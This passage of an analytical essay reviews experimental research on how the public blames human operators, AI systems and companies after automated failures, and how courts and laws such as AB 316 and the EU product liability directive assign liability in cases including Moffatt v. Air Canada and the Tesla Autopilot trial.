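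Adding a human driver changes this. In *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, Awad, Levine and their co-authors (2020) asked nearly 4,000 people about cars that had killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a primary driver and a secondary driver who could intervene, and either could be a human or a machine. Participants rated the blame and causal responsibility of the human and of the car or its maker on separate scales from 0 to 100.

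In some stories, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly swerved into the pedestrian. Participants rated the driver who made the mistake about 60 points higher than the other driver, and whether that driver was the human or the machine made little difference. In other stories, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to intervene, so both were at fault. Participants then rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in each of the first two studies.

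This happened partly because people blamed the machine less when a human was also involved. A machine that drove alone and hit the pedestrian got a blame score of 75.6. The score was 59.5 if a human was supposed to be monitoring the machine, and 48.5 if the human was driving and the machine was supposed to be monitoring.

The gap shrank in more realistic tests. It was about 11 points when 375 people read what looked like newspaper articles, and only 2.6 points when the researchers repeated that test on a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Even this small gap was statistically reliable, and most demographic groups leaned the same way. But an organization counting on the public to blame the operator should probably not expect the 17-point advantage found in the early studies.

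The tendency may also require that the human and the machine share a task or that one supervises the other. In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) gave 628 people stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which a human and a machine each acted autonomously. Participants blamed whichever one had broken a norm, and they treated humans and machines alike. The more they blamed one, the less they blamed the other. This agrees with Awad and Levine's results for stories in which only one driver made a mistake, and it suggests that people blame whichever agent is clearly at fault.

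### The power to override

In many workplaces the human's main job is to take over from the machine or reject its output. Avery tested how people eligible for American juries judge someone in that role in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*. In the first experiment, 30 people read sixteen reports of accidents in which a car's AI had told the driver to take over. The reports varied in how often the driver had practiced, how difficult the situation was and how long the driver had been in control. On a scale from 0 (definitely the driver's fault) to 100 (definitely the AI's), the average answer was 12.5, and no report averaged above 28.

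The result barely changed when new groups of 30 compared the driver with the AI's developers (12.5) or with the company that created it (15.4). Another 35 people answered questions about blame, legal liability and proximate cause, the legal term for a cause close enough to a harm to justify liability. They did not distinguish between the three and assigned each mainly to the driver.

Avery calls this tendency "fumble bias," but the car stories alone do not prove a bias. The human was driving at the time of each crash, and in some cases had been for half an hour or more, so a careful judge might also blame the driver for many of them. The stories also included no version in which one human handed the wheel to another.

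A second experiment, with 130 people, compared advice from an AI with advice from a human expert. In the scenario, a judge followed a recommendation to set bail at $40,000 for a young Black man, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The man could not pay and spent a significant time in jail before the charges were dropped, and auditors later suspected racial bias. The judge had a duty to review the case in both versions. On a scale where lower scores put more fault on the judge, the average was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the expert. Participants therefore shifted about nine points more fault onto the judge when the advice came from an AI, which is close to the gaps that Nyilasy and colleagues found with their invented bank.

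Avery then gave the AI version to 80 more people. Half of them also read about research showing that people perform badly when a machine hands them a decision. Their average was 49.4, almost an even split, compared with 38.3 for the others. The added text said that handoffs set people up for failure, so some participants may have followed the hint. Even so, the extra blame on the human seems to depend on people knowing little about the human's position. An operator's lawyer or union can supply that information, and an employer that blames the operator has a reason to leave it out.

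Arnestad, Meyers and colleagues (2024), in *The existence of manual mode increases human blame for AI mistakes*, found that people blame a human more when that person has the option to take control, even without the time or ability to use it. In one of the experiments, described by Dinerstein (2024) in *The Illusion of Control*, 136 Norwegians read about an autonomous car that swerved into traffic and badly hurt two people. Half of them read that the car had a manual mode, which the owner had chosen not to use. That half condemned the owner more than the other half did and held the manufacturer less liable.

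The researchers found the same pattern with a robot surgeon, an automated investment adviser and an AI radiologist whose patient died after it mistook an early cancer for healthy tissue. When a human could have overridden the AI, participants blamed the human more and the manufacturer or hospital less. Participants were answering survey questions about a short story, whereas a jury in a malpractice case would also hear evidence on how the radiologist used the AI and what a competent colleague would have seen.

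In a further experiment, 454 Americans read about a car that injured a child. When the car had a manual mode, participants believed more strongly that the human had caused the accident and found it easier to imagine the human preventing it. This was true even if they had read that the AI was less likely to make mistakes than a person.

Most of the 97 Americans in another experiment still preferred a car with a manual mode, even though it cost 10% more and the autonomous mode drove better. A manufacturer that adds a manual mode can therefore sell a popular feature and reduce its own share of the blame. If the driver cannot realistically use that mode in an emergency, the result resembles Elish's moral crumple zone.

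People outside the United States and Norway are also willing to blame a human supervisor. In an experiment described in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* (2024), participants in the United States, Japan and Germany held people responsible for harm that AI systems caused under their supervision. This suggests that an organization will seldom persuade the public that no human was responsible, though it does not answer Matthias's question of whether the people blamed deserve it.

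### Judging oneself

An operator who has to explain a failure has a motive to blame the machine. Dong and Bocian (2023), in *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias*, studied this motive in three preregistered experiments with 1,259 people. In the first, 391 Americans imagined that a self-driving Tesla set to an "Assertive" style had hit a pedestrian. The car belonged either to them or to a person called Alex. On a scale from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50, they judged themselves slightly less harshly (−32.6) than Alex (−36.0). They also credited the car with slightly more agency, such as the ability to sense its surroundings, when it was their own (3.9 out of 7) than when it was Alex's (3.5).

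The differences are small. Dong and Bocian compared oneself with another person, with an AI present in both cases, while Nyilasy and colleagues mainly compared an AI teammate with a human one. The results therefore don't necessarily contradict Nyilasy and colleagues' finding that participants took on more responsibility when they worked with an AI.

Nyilasy and colleagues' fourth study compared how much people blamed themselves and another employee when the teammate was either an AI or a human. With an AI teammate, people gave themselves 55.6 points of blame and another employee 64.1, a difference of 8.5. With a human teammate, they gave themselves 45.3 and another employee 55.1, a difference of 9.8. People therefore went easier on themselves by about as much with an AI teammate as with a human one.

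In their third experiment, Dong and Bocian found that people were similarly lenient toward members of their own group. If this carries over to workplaces, an operator's colleagues might be more willing than outsiders to blame the AI. An internal review and a public inquiry could then reach different conclusions even if everyone involved were sincere.

### Who else people can blame

Nyilasy and colleagues' participants could not blame the bank or the software company, because the slider offered only the employee and the teammate. In other studies that offered more choices, many people chose them. Arnestad and colleagues' participants considered the manufacturer of a car that had been driving itself more liable than the car's owner, whether or not the car had a manual mode. In Avery's study, where the drivers had taken the wheel before they crashed, participants put more fault on the driver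 than on the company.

McManus, Mesick and Rutchick (2024), in *Distributing Blame Among Multiple Entities When Autonomous Technologies Cause Harm*, examined this shift directly in cases where drivers could hand control to a car or soldiers could hand their duties to robots. People blamed a human who drove or fought more than one who left the task to a machine. When the human was less involved in the harm, or did not know about the programming that led to it, people shifted blame to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives. The pattern was the same whether participants rated each party separately or divided a fixed total among them. The design of a response slider may affect how much blame the operator gets, but it probably does not explain why blame moves away from people who had little part in the harm.

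Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* summarizes an experiment by Longin et al. (2023) in which a driver used either an AI assistant or an ordinary navigation instrument. Participants said the AI assistant was only a tool, but they still held it partly responsible for the outcome. They did not hold the ordinary instrument responsible. They credited the AI assistant for successes more often than they blamed it for failures. A vendor could benefit from this difference, since its product would share the praise for good results while users took more of the blame for bad ones.

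### Putting the results together

In the laboratory experiment by Feier and colleagues, the delegator gave up the whole task and could not check the result, but had seen in trial runs how often the machine made mistakes. The bank employee in the study by Nyilasy and colleagues, by contrast, worked alongside the AI and might have caught its mistake.

The measures also differ. A participant could hold a delegator fully responsible for a failure and still pay him a bonus, because the decision to use the machine had been reasonable. The same people might therefore forgive a manager who bought a well-tested system while blaming the employee who was supervising it when it failed. The evidence that they would forgive the manager is thin, because it rests on one comparison with a p-value of 0.041. Several independent studies support the prediction that they would blame the employee.

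In the outage example, the engineer could have rejected the agent's change but approved it within seconds. Outsiders who know only this will probably blame her more than they would if a human colleague had proposed the change. The vendor's explanation therefore fits people's intuitions better than the retailer's. If the retailer blames the agent, it can expect customers to ask why its engineer approved the change, and its loss of goodwill, R, may exceed the $3 million in the table.

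Suppose instead that the agent had made the change without anyone's approval. People would then have no supervisor to blame, and the studies of machines acting alone suggest that they would judge the agent harshly. McManus and colleagues' results suggest that some of this blame would reach the vendor and its executives. A vendor thus has a reason to recommend human approval even where it adds little safety. (It may also recommend approval because it works, and the experiments cannot distinguish the two motives.)

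The vendor would be in the weakest position if the agent had overridden a correct decision by the engineer. In the shared-control cases that Awad and Levine tested, people blamed the machine more than the human only when the machine had overridden a correct human decision. Blaming the engineer would be much less credible in such a case, provided the logs showed what had happened and someone outside the vendor could read them.

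### From short stories to real organizations

Nearly all of this evidence comes from vignettes, short invented stories that participants read and judge within minutes. Awad and Levine point out that people judging a real crash also encounter upsetting details, opinion articles and the views of community leaders, all of which can change their judgments. They also note that research finding large differences between hypothetical and real situations finds them mostly in what people do themselves, and less in how they judge others. By that standard, the findings about blaming oneself are the least certain to apply to real cases. A participant risks nothing by accepting 56% of the responsibility for an imaginary loan decision, but a real loan officer who did so might lose her job.

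Participants reading a vignette also have a neutral, reliable narrator, who tells them who was in control, whether there was an override and what an audit found. After a real failure, the public often hears first from an organization that has chosen which of these facts to mention. In Avery's last experiment, participants who read about the problems of handoffs assigned less fault to the judge than those who did not, so the choice of facts could matter more than any general tendency to blame humans or machines.

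The scenarios leave out most of what an organizational explanation would contain. Nyilasy and colleagues told participants that an investigation had held the team responsible, but did not describe the team's workload, its deadlines or who had chosen the AI. Participants might have blamed the bank's managers if they had known of a quota of 90 files a day. Nyilasy and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only one industry and measured only what people said about responsibility. They did not measure whether people would report an error, accept a penalty or compensate a victim.

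Feier and colleagues observed people spending real money, but the leniency they found was worth about 44 euro cents per person, among strangers who would not meet again in the experiment. A company deciding whether to dismiss an engineer or cancel a software contract has far more at stake and will have to keep working with whomever it does not blame.

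## Experiments: whether the organization itself escapes blame

A customer of the retailer in the outage example has to decide whether to shop there again, and she has little reason to divide the fault between the engineer and the agent. The cost model included the assumption that she would forgive the retailer slightly more easily if the agent, rather than the engineer, had caused the outage. Marketing researchers have tested that assumption.

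Srinivasan and Abi (2021), in *When Algorithms Fail*, asked 403 people to rate an invented investment firm. Some read that the firm had lost clients' money through an error by either an algorithm or a financial manager. Others read only that it used algorithms, or employees, to reduce clients' risks. Without an error, the firm scored 5.55 with algorithms and 5.31 with employees, not a reliable difference. With an error, it scored 4.55 if the algorithm had made it and 3.63 if the manager had. The algorithm's error therefore lowered the firm's score by 1.00 point, about 40% less than the 1.68-point drop after the manager's error.

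People also gave more money to a company whose algorithm had failed. In another experiment, 157 people read about an electronics retailer whose charity advertisement had called Covid-19 "the Chinese virus." They could donate up to $1.50 of their pay through the retailer. They gave an average of 20.7 cents if algorithms had designed the advertisement and 7.8 cents if managers had. (A similar experiment counted the pieces of advice people gave a company, but the reported group averages, 3.19 and 2.49, do not fit the reported overall average of 2.52.)

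Srinivasan and Abi think people judge a company less harshly for an algorithm's error because they see less of a mind in an algorithm and so hold it less responsible. They tested this with a story about a Fiat Chrysler recall. Participants rated the company 0.42 points higher when the story attributed the defect to an algorithm rather than to employees. This explanation accounts for only 0.13 of those points, so something else must explain most of the difference.

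### When the discount disappears

Srinivasan and Abi then varied the kind of algorithm, the task and the company's response. The table shows the organization's average rating, where higher is better.

| Case | Condition | Algorithm's error | Human error | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment losses | Plain algorithm | 4.25 | 3.63 | +0.62 |
| Investment losses | Algorithm named Charles | 3.74 | 3.63 | +0.11 |
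| Offensive tweets | Plain algorithm | 4.76 | 4.20 | +0.56 |
| Offensive tweets | Machine learning | 4.21 | 4.20 | +0.01 |
| Bad clothing choices | Stylist works alone | 3.82 | 3.37 | +0.45 |
| Bad clothing choices | Stylist works with the customer | 3.41 | 3.48 | −0.07 |
| Unfair college rejections | Error in using test scores | 4.46 | 3.99 | +0.47 |
| Unfair college rejections | Error in judging personality | 3.76 | 4.28 | −0.52 |
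| Car recall | Company adds technological supervision | 4.71 | 4.15 | +0.56 |
| Car recall | Company adds human supervision | 4.13 | 4.63 | −0.50 |

The differences of 0.45 or more are statistically significant, and the smaller ones are not. A human name, machine learning and interaction with customers each removed the discount, while a task that called for subjective judgment reversed it. Participants rated the university lower when an algorithm misjudged Asian American applicants' personalities than when employees did. They may have objected to using an algorithm for that job at all, and so blamed whoever decided to use it.

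Most current AI systems rely on machine learning, and many also talk with customers or make subjective judgments, so these results suggest that companies should expect little or no reduction in blame when such systems fail. The machine learning result is harder to interpret than the others, because participants did not reliably see the learning algorithm as more human than the plain one. They may have thought that Twitter took a risk by using a system that teaches itself.

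The recall results suggest that people want the remedy to match the fault. Fiat Chrysler did better by promising more technological supervision after an algorithm's error and more supervision by managers after an employee's error. Companies often promise human review whatever the cause, as Facebook did in 2017 after an algorithm's error led it to display anti-Semitic advertisements. In *Sorry, Siri*, Brooks reports that Srinivasan advises companies to highlight technological supervision and says it may be wiser not to publicize human supervision. A company that followed this advice would hide human checks from its customers even when those checks were the best fix.

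### Outrage at discrimination

When the harm is discrimination, people also care about the motive. Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, in *Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, argue that algorithms provoke less outrage because people don't think of them as prejudiced. In their main test, 770 Americans read about an invented technology company that hired almost no women because either a human resources specialist or a self-learning AI system gave women low ratings in the first round of screening. On a scale from 0 to 100, outrage at the discrimination averaged 73.4 when the specialist did the screening and 61.1 when the AI did. Participants also thought the AI was less prejudiced than the specialist, and this statistically accounted for the difference in outrage.

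The researchers recruited more participants after seeing no significant difference among the first 240, which raises the risk of a false positive. But the final difference was large relative to its margin of error, and five other experiments gave the same result, including one with about 1,500 people in the UK.

Outrage at the screening does not translate directly into outrage at the company. Bigman and colleagues asked another group how angry they were at the company twice, before and after they learned of the discrimination. Before, the average was 23.6 if the company used an AI and 11.4 if it used a specialist, because many people dislike the idea of a machine screening job applicants. Afterward, the averages were 64.5 and 60.2, which is not a significant difference. Outrage rose less at the company with the AI, but that company had started from a worse position and gained nothing overall.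 (The first question may have made people dwell on their dislike of AI screening.)

In another experiment, each participant judged two companies side by side, one with an AI and one with a specialist. Participants judged the company with the AI less negatively when both companies discriminated (an average of 54.4, compared with 59.7 for the other company), but also less positively when both hired unusually many women (41.9, compared with 50.8).

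Information about who built the AI can also remove the advantage. On a seven-point scale, outrage at a hiring program averaged 5.52 when participants knew nothing about its makers. It rose to 5.83 when the program came from a company known for treating women badly, about the same as for a human specialist (5.85). It fell to 4.96 when the company had female founders and managers and paid men and women equally. An employer that blames its hiring software therefore gives journalists a reason to investigate the developer, and their findings could help or hurt the employer.

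The advantage was larger when participants judged legal liability. Bigman and colleagues told 225 men that rejected applicants were suing the company for intentional discrimination under Title VII, part of the US Civil Rights Act of 1964. Agreement that the company was liable averaged 49.1 if an AI had rated the applicants and 66.6 if a specialist had. The lower agreement in the AI case makes some sense, since such a claim requires proof of intent and the story mentioned nobody who intended to reject women. The result may therefore not apply to claims that don't require such proof.

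The researchers chose only men for this experiment because they wanted people whom the discrimination did not affect. In the UK experiment, the AI clearly reduced outrage among men, but the reduction among women fell just short of significance. The people discriminated against might therefore be less forgiving. However, the experiments in *For Me or Against Me?* found that people who got an unfavorable decision reacted less negatively if it came from an AI, because they thought it was fairer. Those decisions need not have involved discrimination, so they are closer to an ordinary loan refusal than to the discrimination at AeonTech, the company in Bigman and colleagues' study.

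Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023) found that when people thought an algorithm's decision was more unfair or harmful, they blamed its designers and users more, but their judgment of the AI hardly changed. This is another reason to doubt that an AI can take much of the blame when the harm is serious.

### When the company names the culprit

A company that blames its AI in a press release has to convince people that the claim is true, unlike the neutral narrator in most of these experiments.

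Antonetti and Baghi (2019), in *When Blame-Giving Crisis Communications are Persuasive*, studied companies that blamed an employee or a supplier. Across four experiments, they found that blaming someone else could make a company seem more ethical than apologizing or staying silent, and that people then intended to criticize it less to others. This worked only when a credible third party identified the culprit and the company gave vivid details about them.

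Shifting blame also worked only when people trusted the company doing it. To make some participants suspicious, Antonetti and Baghi had them read about a semiconductor company that had reported rising profits while its profits were actually falling by about $37 million. Others read about a new Volkswagen. When people doubted the honesty of the company shifting blame, they saw the attempt as manipulative, and it backfired.

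Antonetti and Baghi found in *Who can afford to blame?* (2024) that shifting blame worked better for small companies and for those with a good record of social responsibility. It backfired for large companies without such a record. People who were very concerned about the crisis rejected attempts to shift blame.

None of these culprits was an AI, but a retailer that blames its AI vendor is blaming a supplier. These results suggest that doing so would work best for a small retailer if an outside investigator had already faulted the vendor. It would probably work worst with customers whose orders the outage had ruined, who are also the most likely to leave.

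A company can also blame its customers. In *Empathic Mirroring Responses to Compensate for AI Chatbot Failures*, Jimenez Barreto, Kapuscinski and colleagues (2025) gave 586 Americans a news story about an airline's chatbot failure. The story blamed the airline, the chatbot, its developer or the customers. In every version, the airline then denied responsibility and blamed the customers, with or without expressing empathy.

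When the airline blamed customers without empathy, its reputation averaged 3.96 out of 7 if the news story had also blamed customers and 3.46 if it had blamed someone else. (The paper labels these groups inconsistently, but its conclusion describes them this way.) This fits Antonetti and Baghi's finding that blame needs outside support. When the airline showed empathy, the average was about 4.3 regardless of whom the news story had blamed. Jimenez Barreto and colleagues conclude that blaming customers with empathy can greatly reduce the damage to a company's reputation. But they did not test an apology or a statement blaming the chatbot, and either might have worked better for the airline.

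Choi (2024) tested an apology in *The Role of Ethics of Care Messaging in AI Crisis Communication*. In her experiment, 532 people read about Hexxa, an invented company whose AI hiring tool reportedly favored men. Depending on the version, Hexxa apologized, made an excuse, or denied that its recruiters had ever used the tool. In the excuse, which came close to blaming the AI, Hexxa called the bias an unintended consequence of the algorithm's design and said that outside data had introduced it.

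Participants rated Hexxa's reputation before and after its response. The average rating fell from 4.2 to 3.8 after the denial, barely changed after the excuse, and rose from 4.0 to 5.0 after the apology. People were also more willing to recommend Hexxa after the apology than after the denial or the excuse.

The apology may have succeeded partly because of what accompanied it. Many of the messages also expressed care for the people affected, and some promised action. One version of the denial included $2 million for diversity and ethics. Among the messages without such content, the apology did not improve people's relationship with Hexxa significantly more than the denial did. The basic excuse also dismissed gender bias as one of the "small issues" that can happen from time to time, which may have annoyed people more than the reference to the algorithm did. Choi's results are therefore good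 evidence against making light of an AI's mistake, but weaker evidence against truthfully saying that the AI made it.

### Officials who follow an algorithm

Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024) point out in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers* that public officials sometimes adopt algorithms partly to justify difficult decisions. Some ethicists worry that officials will then rely on the algorithms too much, either because they trust the advice or because they fear punishment if they ignore it and turn out to be wrong. Ozer and colleagues tested these concerns in two preregistered experiments about judges, with three representative American samples. The results did not support their hypotheses.

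In Avery's bail experiment, participants assigned more fault to a judge who followed an AI's advice than to one who followed a human expert's. Neither project gives judges much reason to expect that following an algorithm will protect them from blame. But judges have a duty to review each case and make the final decision under their own names. An agency whose software refuses benefits automatically has no such person for the public to blame. It resembles the participants in Feier and colleagues' experiment who handed over the whole task and may have escaped some blame by doing so.

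### How cheap it is to blame the AI

The cost model put the retailer's goodwill loss at $3 million for blaming the AI and $4 million for blaming the engineer. That difference is plausible for a simple algorithm whose role is not in dispute, but probably too large for an AI agent. The agent learns from data, writes messages to the engineer and proposes its own solutions, so it has several of the features that removed the advantage of blaming an algorithm for the companies in Srinivasan and Abi's experiments.

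But the evidence on humanlike systems is mixed. Bigman and colleagues described the same hiring algorithm to some people as a calculating tool and to others as something that forms its own tastes and opinions, like a person on a hiring committee. The humanlike description made the algorithm seem more prejudiced (59.8 versus 46.4), but outrage was almost identical (51.8 and 52.1). The researchers suggest that people are also more inclined to trust and forgive a humanlike machine, which would cancel out the extra outrage.

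Srinivasan and Abi's participants rated the company and decided how much to donate through it, while Bigman and colleagues' participants reported their outrage at the discrimination. Ratings and donations are closer to what a company stands to lose, so it seems more likely than not that the discount shrinks as AI comes to seem more like an agent. However, none of these experiments asked participants to judge a system that could carry out long tasks by itself.

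Growing familiarity with AI could have the opposite effect. Among 155 employees of Norwegian technology companies, those who said they knew more about AI showed a larger gap between their outrage at discrimination by a human and by an algorithm. If knowledge causes this, the public may become more forgiving of algorithms as it learns about them. But the participants all worked in technology and rated their own knowledge.

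Losing the discount would not change the retailer's choice in the outage example. Even if the agent's humanlike qualities raised the goodwill loss from $3 million to $5 million, blaming the AI would cost a total of $9 million, versus $11 million for blaming the engineer. The experiments on company statements give the retailer a better reason to hesitate, since an apology might win back more goodwill than blaming anyone or anything in particular.

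For a company that sells AI, a small reduction in blame from consumers matters much less than the effect on sales. Srinivasan and Abi note that Microsoft warned investors in 2018 that flawed algorithms could damage its brand, and that Google's parent company, Alphabet, did the same in 2019. Choi cites a CNN report that Google's shares lost $100 billion in value after its Bard chatbot made an error in a demonstration in February 2023. This fall doesn't show how investors would have reacted to an employee's mistake, but a presenter's slip would have given them much less reason to doubt the product.

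## What each explanation is worth in court

In the outage example, the retailer and the vendor owed about the same legal payments whichever explanation they gave. In real lawsuits, the choice between blaming a machine and blaming its user can shift tens of millions of dollars. Four legal rules account for most of that difference.

Under respondeat superior, an employer is liable for its employees' wrongs, however carefully it hired and trained them. A bank that tells a court its loan officer was careless has therefore conceded much of what the applicant needed to prove. No such rule covers an AI system. Courts treat it as a tool and examine the conduct of the people who chose and used it.

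Courts usually assess liability for AI failures under the law of negligence. An injured person has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused them a loss. Blaming the AI can help a defendant who also proves that it selected, tested and supervised the system carefully. If the developer and the deployer both did everything a reasonable company would do, the victim may recover nothing.

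Under strict product liability, a company that makes or sells a defective product can be liable without proof that it was careless. A developer that says its AI malfunctioned comes close to admitting a defect, so developers usually argue that the user misused the product or ignored its warnings.

Courts also divide fault by percentage. Suppose a victim loses $1 million, and a jury assigns 30% of the fault to the developer, 60% to the operator and 10% to the victim. The court first subtracts the victim's share, which leaves $900,000. In some American states, the developer owes only its $300,000. In others, the victim can collect the full $900,000 from the developer, which must try to recover $600,000 from the operator. A jury cannot assign a percentage to the AI, so whatever the AI contributed ends up in the share of some person or company.

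An employer therefore gains little in a victim's lawsuit by blaming its own operator, but a developer may gain a lot, because the operator usually works for someone else or is a private customer.

### Air Canada's chatbot

The best-known attempt to blame an AI in court is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario in November 2022, Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two one-way flights and applied for the reduction within a week. The airline refused because its policy, on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded requests made after travel.

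Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives," including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that the airline was in effect suggesting that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions." His words are often misattributed to the airline. Taken literally, the argument would also have excused Air Canada if a human agent had typed the same advice, which contradicts the ordinary rule that employers are liable for what their employees do in the course of their work.

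Rivers treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation. A company must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate, and he saw no difference between a chatbot and any other part of the website. Air Canada pointed out that the correct policy was one click away, but Rivers replied that customers had no reason to check one part of a website against another. He ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

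Sookman (2024) calls *Moffatt v. Air Canada* an incremental development, since earlier law had dealt with companies' liability for tools they had programmed in advance. The decision is also a weak precedent because small-claims decisions do not bind other courts, neither side had a lawyer arguing its case, and the airline provided no evidence about how its chatbot worked. The chatbot may not have used machine learning. A company that could document careful testing might do better, because negligence depends on the care it took.

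A year before the decision, an Air Canada representative admitted to Moffatt by email that the chatbot's words were misleading, and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. The airline therefore already had a truthful explanation on file when it gave the tribunal a much worse one.

### What California has barred

California has banned one version of the argument by statute. AB 316, which took effect on January 1, 2026, applies to defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm. They may not argue in their defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted" and writes that some AI developers had attempted this defense. The state's labor federation supported the bill, while the California Chamber of Commerce and the technology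 group TechNet opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316*.

Under the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), the defendant may still present other evidence about causation and foreseeability, and evidence of "the comparative fault of any other person or entity." Senators amended the bill in September 2025 to clarify which defenses and evidence remained available.

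Suppose a delivery robot hits a pedestrian while a remote operator is assigned to watch its camera feed. The manufacturer may not argue that the robot acted on its own, but it may argue that nobody could have foreseen what the robot did, which is close to Matthias's responsibility gap. It may also argue that the operator should have pressed the stop button. The argument about the operator is probably easier to prove, since the manufacturer needs only a recording of the operator looking away.

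AB 316 may change less than it appears to. The defense it bans, blaming the AI, was already weak because courts could never assign an AI system a share of the fault. Defendants can still use the stronger defense of blaming the operator.

### Two European directives

The European Union has restricted that second defense with *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces its 1985 product liability rules and covers products that reach the market from December 9, 2026. Older products stay under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies them (Product Law Perspective, 2026). The directive counts software as a product, except for free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a business.

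A claimant must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but does not have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must consider any ability it has to keep learning after it goes on sale. Courts presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence, or if the claimant shows that an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage. They also presume a defect if the technology is so complex that proof is excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions.

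Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced when a third party also contributed to the damage. If a defective driving system and an inattentive driver together injure a pedestrian, the manufacturer owes the pedestrian full compensation. National law determines whether it can then recover some of the money from the driver. Under Article 15, the manufacturer cannot limit by contract what it owes the injured person. The manufacturer can still ask for a reduction if the injured person was at fault, so blaming the operator remains useful when the operator is also the victim.

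The manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This is a limited form of the responsibility gap. The relevant time includes any period in which the manufacturer still controls the product, for example through updates.

Only private individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, physical or psychological injury, damage to property that they do not use exclusively for work, and loss of personal data files. The self-employed applicants whom the bank refused and the retailer whose shop went offline could not use it. The directive places liability mainly on manufacturers and importers. A deployer is liable as a manufacturer if it built the system for its own use, sold it under its own name or substantially modified it.

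The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 that would have helped people bring fault-based claims, including claims against organizations that use AI. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's breach of duty had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it expected no agreement. A loan applicant who sues a European bank over a faulty model must still rely on national liability law and on existing rules against discrimination and misuse of data.

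### The safety driver in Tempe

Criminal law can divide responsibility very differently from an accident investigation. Elish opens with the Uber crash in Tempe in March 2018, in which a car that was driving itself hit Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road at night. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was looking at her phone.

In November 2019, the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because her phone had distracted her. It also listed contributing factors at Uber, including inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of the drivers, and a failure to deal with people's tendency to stop paying attention to automation that usually works, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's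 decision to cross outside a crosswalk and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The Board's technical findings were damaging to Uber. The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the crash but kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or an unknown object. Each change erased the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. Its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. When the system finally detected that a collision was imminent, it waited one second before responding, a deliberate delay meant to prevent false alarms. Uber had also cut the staff in each test car from two people to one.

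Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, on undisclosed terms. In March 2019, eight months before the Board published its conclusions, an Arizona prosecutor, Sheila Polk, found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company. She did not explain her reasoning in detail. In 2020, a grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

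The Board and the prosecutors agreed that Vasquez was at fault, so her conviction does not show that she was blamed for something she did not do. Video of a driver looking at her phone is also much easier to present to a jury than a poor safety culture, for which many managers each bear a small part of the responsibility (Nissenbaum's "problem of many hands"). But Vasquez, the only person convicted, did not control the one-second delay or the decision to have her work alone, and the company that made those choices faced no charges.

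Federal law also bars the Board's accident reports, and the conclusions in them, as evidence in damages suits, although the parties can use the investigators' factual records. Congress wanted to keep investigations separate from disputes over money. Under this rule, a jury may never see the most thorough organizational explanation of an accident.

### Benavides v. Tesla

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the SUV.

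Tesla told NPR (2025) that the crash "had nothing to do with Tesla's Autopilot technology" and that a distracted driver had caused it. McGee, the driver, had accepted responsibility and had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control. But some Autopilot features were still on, according to a pretrial order by the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida (2025). The two sides disagreed about whether automatic emergency braking was one of them.

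The plaintiffs argued that Tesla's design made the crash more likely. They named three missing features: software to prevent drivers from using Autopilot on unsuitable roads, a camera to check that drivers were paying attention, and automatic braking for hazards outside the car's lane. In August 2025, a jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. It valued the victims' losses at about $129 million, so Tesla's share was $42.6 million. It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant's own conduct. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs and was not a defendant.

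If the jury had assigned all the fault to Tesla, the company would have owed about $86 million more in compensation. Blaming the driver was a valuable defense, but it did not prevent punitive damages of more than twice that amount. McGee's distraction did not rebut the other points raised against Tesla at trial. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes that these included suggestions that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, as well as evidence about earlier crashes and Tesla's exaggerated claims for Autopilot.

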